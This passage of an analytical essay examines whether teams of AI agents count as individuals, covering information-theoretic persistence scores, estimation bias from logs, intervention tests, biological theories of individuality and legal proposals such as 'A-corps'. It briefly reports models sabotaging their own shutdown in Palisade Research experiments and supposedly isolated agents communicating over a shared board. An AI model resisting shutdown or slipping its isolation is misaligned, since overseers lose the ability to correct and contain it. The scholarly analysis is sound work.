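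METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Such a record establishes that agents used a shared channel. To learn whether they formed a coupled unit, an analyst would also need their states before and after they read the board, and a comparison with agents that did not read it.

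Observation without intervention can show how well one state predicts the next, whether a record of the environment improves the prediction, and whether an agent's real teammates predict its behavior better than teammates from another run do. It can also count against a specific claim, such as the claim that a team's files preserve its plans for later sessions. If the files' contents do not help to predict what later sessions do, that is evidence against the claim, provided the files varied and the record is long enough. A successful prediction is usually consistent with several causes.

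Riedl assigned the prompts in his experiment, so differences between its three conditions are effects of the prompts. But he did not alter one agent's guess to see how the others would respond, so the influence of one agent on another remains an inference.

### How to measure a group from its logs

Suppose three agents work from a shared task board, and the logs cover 200 time steps. An analyst has to reduce each agent's text to a small number of states, and the number matters more than one might expect. A naive estimate of mutual information counts how often each combination of states occurs and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. With few data, chance patterns then look like information. For two unrelated variables with r and c states, observed over N independent steps, the estimate is too high by about

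(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 16 states for each variable and 200 steps, the formula gives 225/277, or about 0.8 bits. It is a first approximation, and its result is somewhat low here because 200 steps cannot cover all 256 possible combinations.

Limited data inflates the conditional scores more. If S, E and S′ are all pure noise with 16 equally likely states each, all three true scores are 0, but naive estimates from 200 steps average about 0.9 bits for A* and 2.4 bits for both A and nC. Most combinations of S and E occur only once or twice, so they appear to determine S′. The noise then resembles the lamp with the push-button, and the analyst would report a strongly colonial group.

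With four states per variable, such as planning, working, checking and waiting, the expected bias falls to about 0.03 bits for A* and 0.13 bits for A and nC. The real bias may be larger, because neighbouring steps in a log usually resemble each other and 200 steps therefore contain less evidence than 200 independent samples. Three agents with four states each have 64 joint states, which is again too many. The analyst can instead score pairs of agents, describe the whole team more coarsely, or fit a model of how the agents respond and calculate the scores from it.

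The time step needs similar care. If the analyst samples whenever any agent acts, the other two will usually not have changed and will look more persistent than they are. It is better to sample only after every agent has had a turn. Riedl and Rosas recommend stating the time step and reporting the result for at least one alternative. The same advice applies to the choice of states.

The analyst can then calculate the scores for each plausible boundary, here one agent, all three agents, and the agents with their board. The record of the environment should include user requests, other people's edits to the board, random seeds and any change of model version. Anything left out will look like noise or, if it changes slowly, like the agents' own memory.

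Before trusting the results, the analyst should run the same code on simulated records of the same length whose correct answers are known. Riedl and Rosas recommend this for information decomposition, using small logical systems such as XOR and AND gates. The private bit, the follower and the lamp would serve as similar tests for A*, A and nC. If the code reports 0.3 bits of nC for the private bit, then 0.3 bits for the real team is not evidence of nC. The next step is the comparison with teammates from other runs, preferably using more than one baseline, since Riedl's results changed with the baseline.

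An experimenter can save the complete state of a software team, including contexts, files and pending messages, and continue from that point many times, which biologists cannot do with living groups. El and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they sampled each vote five times from the same input. The spread of the continuations shows directly how much the saved state determines, without a long record. The experimenter can then change one thing, such as one agent's context or one entry on the board, and run the continuations again. If a change to one agent's context affects the other two only when they can read the board, the agents are coupled through the board, and a boundary that excludes it cuts the connections between them.

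## Whether a high score makes a group an individual

An analyst with good estimates of all three scores must still interpret them. Under the theory, a team and its files are an individual to a high degree if their A* is high, but some things that hardly anyone would call individuals have an even higher A*.

### Persistence without upkeep

A private bit that never changes has the highest organismal and colonial scores that one bit allows, and larger stores of such bits score higher. Suppose an archive holds a million random bits, different in every run, and nobody reads or alters them. Its A* and A are each a million bits, far higher than those of any agent team in the toy models, and its nC is 0. A rock is a smaller example. If an observer records the cracks in many rocks, today's cracks will predict tomorrow's almost perfectly.

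Krakauer and colleagues could reply that individuality comes in degrees, so a rock may have a little of it. But the archive would then have far more than any of the teams. Dividing by size doesn't help, because each of the archive's bits already scores the maximum. Krakauer and colleagues also write that they think of individuals as dynamical processes, not stationary objects. That would exclude the archive, but the formulas still apply to it. Elsewhere they treat near-maximal transmission as *evidence* for individuality, and evidence can be useful even if it sometimes misleads. But if the score is only evidence, being an individual must consist in something else.

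Under the heading of robustness, Krakauer and colleagues ask that whatever generates the data be able to correct errors, because living individuals monitor their internal states and keep deviations small. They think this self-preservation helps to separate biological phenomena from physical ones, but none of the three formulas measures it.

Suppose two teams each store a yes-or-no decision. The first keeps it in one locked file, which an accident reverses in 2.8% of rounds. The second keeps it in three ordinary files. Accidents reverse each file independently in 10% of rounds, and at the end of the round an agent rewrites all three to match the majority. The majority is wrong only if accidents reverse at least two files, which also happens in 2.8% of rounds. An observer who looks at the end of each round therefore measures an A* of 0.816, an A of 0.816 and an nC of 0 for both teams. If the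 observer's record of the environment includes the coming accidents, A* stays at 0.816 for both teams, but A rises to 1 and nC to 0.184. One ordinary file without repair would have an A* of 0.531, so repair raises the score, but the locked file raises it just as much.

An experimenter can tell the teams apart by damaging their files. If the experimenter reverses one of the three files, the second team restores its original decision by the end of the next round in 83% of cases. If the experimenter reverses the locked file, the error is still there after a round in 97% of cases. The second team has no defence against someone who reverses all three files at once, so anyone who claims that a group maintains itself has to specify which disturbances it can withstand. They also have to specify who or what does the repairs, because a team does not maintain itself if server software outside the boundary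 restarts its crashed agents.

Self-maintenance can even lower the score. If a body returns to 37 degrees after every disturbance, whatever its temperature was before, its present temperature carries almost no information about its next one. Likewise, a team that always restores the same fixed plan has an A* of 0 for that plan.

Requiring robustness therefore adds a second criterion, which rules out the rock and the archive but also means that a high score alone is not enough to make a group an individual.

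### What a lens can find

The scores also depend on the observer's choice of variables, time step and runs. A system that stores its state in its surroundings can look environmentally determined at one time step and self-sufficient at another, so one could object that the three kinds of individuality describe the observer's choices more than the system.

Krakauer and colleagues accept that the scores depend on the observer's choices, and they call their measures lenses. They compare them to an infrared camera, which shows patterns that are invisible in ordinary light. The picture depends on the camera, but the warm body exists whichever camera we use. The scores are objective in a similar sense, since two observers who make the same choices will get the same numbers. But we can check an infrared picture with a thermometer, and we have no equally simple way to check that a high-scoring boundary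 encloses an individual.

Krakauer and colleagues made a bolder claim when they introduced the theory in 2014. They wrote that they detect evolved individuals instead of assuming that they exist, and that legitimate individuals propagate information while "spurious aggregations will not". The follower and the bystander are clearly a spurious aggregation, yet together they had a higher A* than the follower and its leader, so the raw score does not support the claim. The 2020 paper still raises the question of whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals in a deep physical sense or only to human perception, but it offers no procedure for answering it.

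Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, reads Krakauer and colleagues as avoiding claims about what really exists, and tries to go further. He imagines three neighbouring cells that swim in directions of 240, 220 and 200 degrees. If we replace them with one larger body that moves at 220 degrees, no cell's direction is off by more than 20 degrees. If the directions are 350, 240 and 80 degrees, the average is about 223, and one cell is off by 143. Bourrat tests a grouping by predicting the group's later state twice, once by following every cell and averaging at the end, and once by averaging first and following only the average. The grouping is acceptable if the two predictions differ by less than some tolerance. Grouping also saves computation, because with 100 operations one can follow ten separate cells for 10 steps, or two groups for 50.

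Testing only one trait can give a misleading result. Cells near the same patch of food will all swim towards it and look like one body, although they would scatter in response to light. Bourrat therefore wants the same grouping to hold for many traits, and suggests checking it separately in each state of the environment. He argues that we can then reasonably treat the group as an individual in most contexts, although it is nothing over and above its parts. He calls this status "quasi-ontological".

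The same test would work for agents. Three agents that read one ticket board may always write about the same topic, so a single topic label describes them well. If a single description does not also fit their spending, their mistakes and the files they edit, then the shared board explains the resemblance and the three are not a unit. An average would not always be the right summary, because some groups, such as a lead and its workers, have members that do different things, and a summary of them would have to show how they divide the work.

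Some systems contain no individuals. Doubrovinski studies a grid in which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. This rule copies every pattern in the same way, and Doubrovinski proves that no region has a better claim to be an individual than any other region of the same shape. A search that keeps the highest-scoring boundary would still identify one region as an individual. Doubrovinski's method considers all regions, but it still has to assume which parts of the system an experimenter could alter separately.

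The claim to find real individuals can therefore be kept only in a conditional form. For a given set of variables and time step, the state inside one boundary may predict its own future better than the state inside any alternative boundary does. The case for calling what that boundary encloses a real individual is stronger if the same boundary still gives the best prediction when the observer changes the variables and the time step, and when an experimenter interferes with the parts.

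### Other accounts of the individual

Biologists have several other ways of picking out individuals, and for groups of agents these sometimes disagree with the information scores.

On one account, an evolutionary individual is a unit of selection. Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers whether humans and AI could together become a new individual of this kind. The combination itself would have to reproduce, vary and pass on its traits. Beaver dams affect evolution but don't qualify, because each generation has to build its own. An AI system that lasts for years and improves through retraining doesn't qualify either, because it persists without reproducing.

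By this standard, a unique team that has kept its own files for years is not a Darwinian individual, however high its A*. An operator could instead copy a whole team with its files and instructions, change a few instructions in each copy, and make further copies of the teams that do best. These teams would have parents and offspring, even if each one lasted for an afternoon and started every task afresh. The inherited instructions stay constant during each team's life, so they would score 0 in a record of one team. A swarm of exact copies also fails Rainey's test, because it has reproduction but no variation for selection to act on. Krakauer and colleagues allow for both views by suggesting that long-lived aggregates might later develop the ability to replicate.

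A second account is based on physiological integration, meaning whatever holds the parts of a body together. According to *Integrating Multicellular Systems*, integration comes in degrees, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes it in terms of division of labour and mutual dependence between parts. The ring of copies that take over one another's states has this mutual dependence, so joint A* and integration agree in that case. They disagree about two copies with separate notes, which have a high joint A* but no integration. A lead that only gives orders is an intermediate case, because it divides the labour but the dependence is not mutual.

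Stencel (2026), in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, distinguishes individuals by whether their parts can leave. A cat's cells cannot leave to live alone or join another cat, so they share a common interest by necessity. Where parts can leave, Stencel calls their common interest contingent. He defines common interest in terms of linked reproductive success, which agents in a team generally lack, but the distinction between parts that can and cannot leave still applies to them. An operator can clear an agent's context and assign it to another team within seconds, so most teams would resemble the contingent kind. The scores do not measure this, because they track a fixed set of variables regardless of which agent currently fills a role.

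On a third account, by the biologists Queller and Strassmann, a unit is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* explains that how the parts are inherited doesn't matter on this account. If two agents disagree about a line in a shared document, and one of them reverses the other's edit in every round, the line's present state perfectly predicts its next one across runs that start with either version. The agents and their document then have an A* of 1 bit and an nC of 0, even though the agents are in constant conflict. Agents that cooperate on a new, unrelated question in every round can have an A* of 0.

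*Contextual organismality* argues against giving a group one fixed position on a graph of cooperation and conflict, because the balance can change with circumstances. Agents that share a budget might likewise cooperate while plenty remains and compete when it runs low.

Copies of a model need not have the same interests, so they may not cooperate. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goal may be indexical, meaning that it counts as achieved only if that agent achieves it. An agent trained to help might want to be the one who helps the user, and two copies with that goal would be rivals. By contrast, *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* reports that there was no conflict at the origin of multicellular life, because the cells in a small clonal group have the same evolutionary interests.

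There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged their own shutdown more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care about their copies. But being told that they would never run again could have had the same effect on models that don't care about their copies.

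The fourth account is autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that Humberto Maturana helped to develop. Krakauer and colleagues relate their own theory to it. A living cell, for example, makes the parts that keep it going, including its membrane. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a similar test to language models and conclude that a model fails it, because its activity neither produces it nor directly affects it.

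A team that writes its own files comes closer. The agents change the files as they work, and the files direct their later work. But the team makes only part of what keeps it going, because it does not produce the weights or the servers. The scores also don't distinguish what a team makes from what it merely has, as happened with the team's private notes. Doubrovinski faces a related problem in looking for a membrane that would mark off an individual in a grid of cells. Random disturbances open a membrane that is an ordinary state, while one made permanent by the grid's laws separates regions without needing maintenance. Doubrovinski concludes that the interesting case is a membrane that repairs itself, and leaves building one as an open problem.

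### Agency and responsibility

Even if these accounts agreed that a group was an individual, it would not follow that the group was an agent. Krakauer and colleagues say that environmental determination detects vortices, and a vortex has no goals. For Barandiaran and Almendros, individuality is only one of three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must also generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment. They argue that a language model fails the second condition and partly fails the third.

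Arbel and colleagues use a less demanding notion of agency. They count a thing as an agent if it behaves as though it pursued fairly coherent goals, so that rewards and penalties can change what it does. They argue that this standard requires neither consciousness nor personhood, and that many AI systems already meet it. None of the information scores tests either notion of agency or measures experience or moral standing.

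Arbel and colleagues separate two legal tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who can be held accountable for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can also act on the systems themselves. They think the second task is necessary because owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do. Holding only owners liable would be like punishing a company for a murder committed by an employee and letting the employee go free.

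The person thin identification is meant to find may not appear in the scores at all. One example is a supervisor who never uses the team's stop switch. If the team causes harm, a court may still first ask why the supervisor didn't use it.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this never deters Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one. If the twins live apart and each one's state depends only on her own past, they are two individuals in both cases according to the information scores. By contrast, the two agents that keep reversing each other's edits are best predicted together, but they have opposed goals,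 and a penalty on one might please the other.

Thick identification requires a stable goal, but A* cannot detect even that unless the analyst compares groups with different goals to see whether each group keeps its own.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating units rather than trying to discover the right ones by measurement. Their unit is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. Each official act would carry a digital certificate, and the AI manager could give subordinate agents certificates for narrower purposes. Certificates can be traced to the owners, which solves the thin problem for certified acts.

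Their solution to the thick problem depends on incentives. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the company would hold both. A manager that gave control to agents with other goals would risk losing these resources, and badly run companies would eventually go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to have coherent goals and to respond to fines, but this market doesn't exist yet. The certificates also work best for contracts and payments, since an agent can break into a neighbour's router without presenting one.

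The company's boundary can differ from that of the group whose past best predicts its own future. When two teams wrote to the same file, the two teams and the file together had the best information scores. If the teams belong to different A-corps, a court still has to keep their debts and assets apart. The scores might help the court consider whether the teams were coordinating through the file, but only an intervention or other causal evidence could establish that one had influenced the other.

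### Different counts for different purposes

Biologists tolerate disagreements of this kind. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives the example of a mule, which is a living organism but does not evolve because it cannot reproduce. *Do heritable immune responses extend physiological individuality?* notes that the physiological, evolutionary and developmental definitions sometimes disagree about what counts as an individual. According to *Reorienting the Debate on Biological Individuality*, few philosophers now defend a single definition for every purpose.

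The householder whose assistant made seventeen copies of itself could also get several correct answers. An engineer who wants to resume the job after a crash needs to know which contexts and files are needed to continue it, and A* can help find them. A developer who discovers a flaw in the weights can treat the assistant and its copies as one model. A lawyer who wants to sue a human may only need to identify the householder. A regulator who wants to deter the agents has to work out which of them share goals.

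*Reorienting the Debate on Biological Individuality* says that this pluralism makes communication between fields difficult. If an incident report attributes damage to "one agent", the developer may take that to mean one model, the engineer one running copy and the lawyer one owner, so the report has to state which is meant. A count can still be wrong under pluralism, because each kind of count has its own test. For example, an experimenter can test the claim that two teams form one working unit through a shared file by cutting off one team's access to it. If neither team then does anything differently, even when the file's contents vary, the claim is probably wrong.
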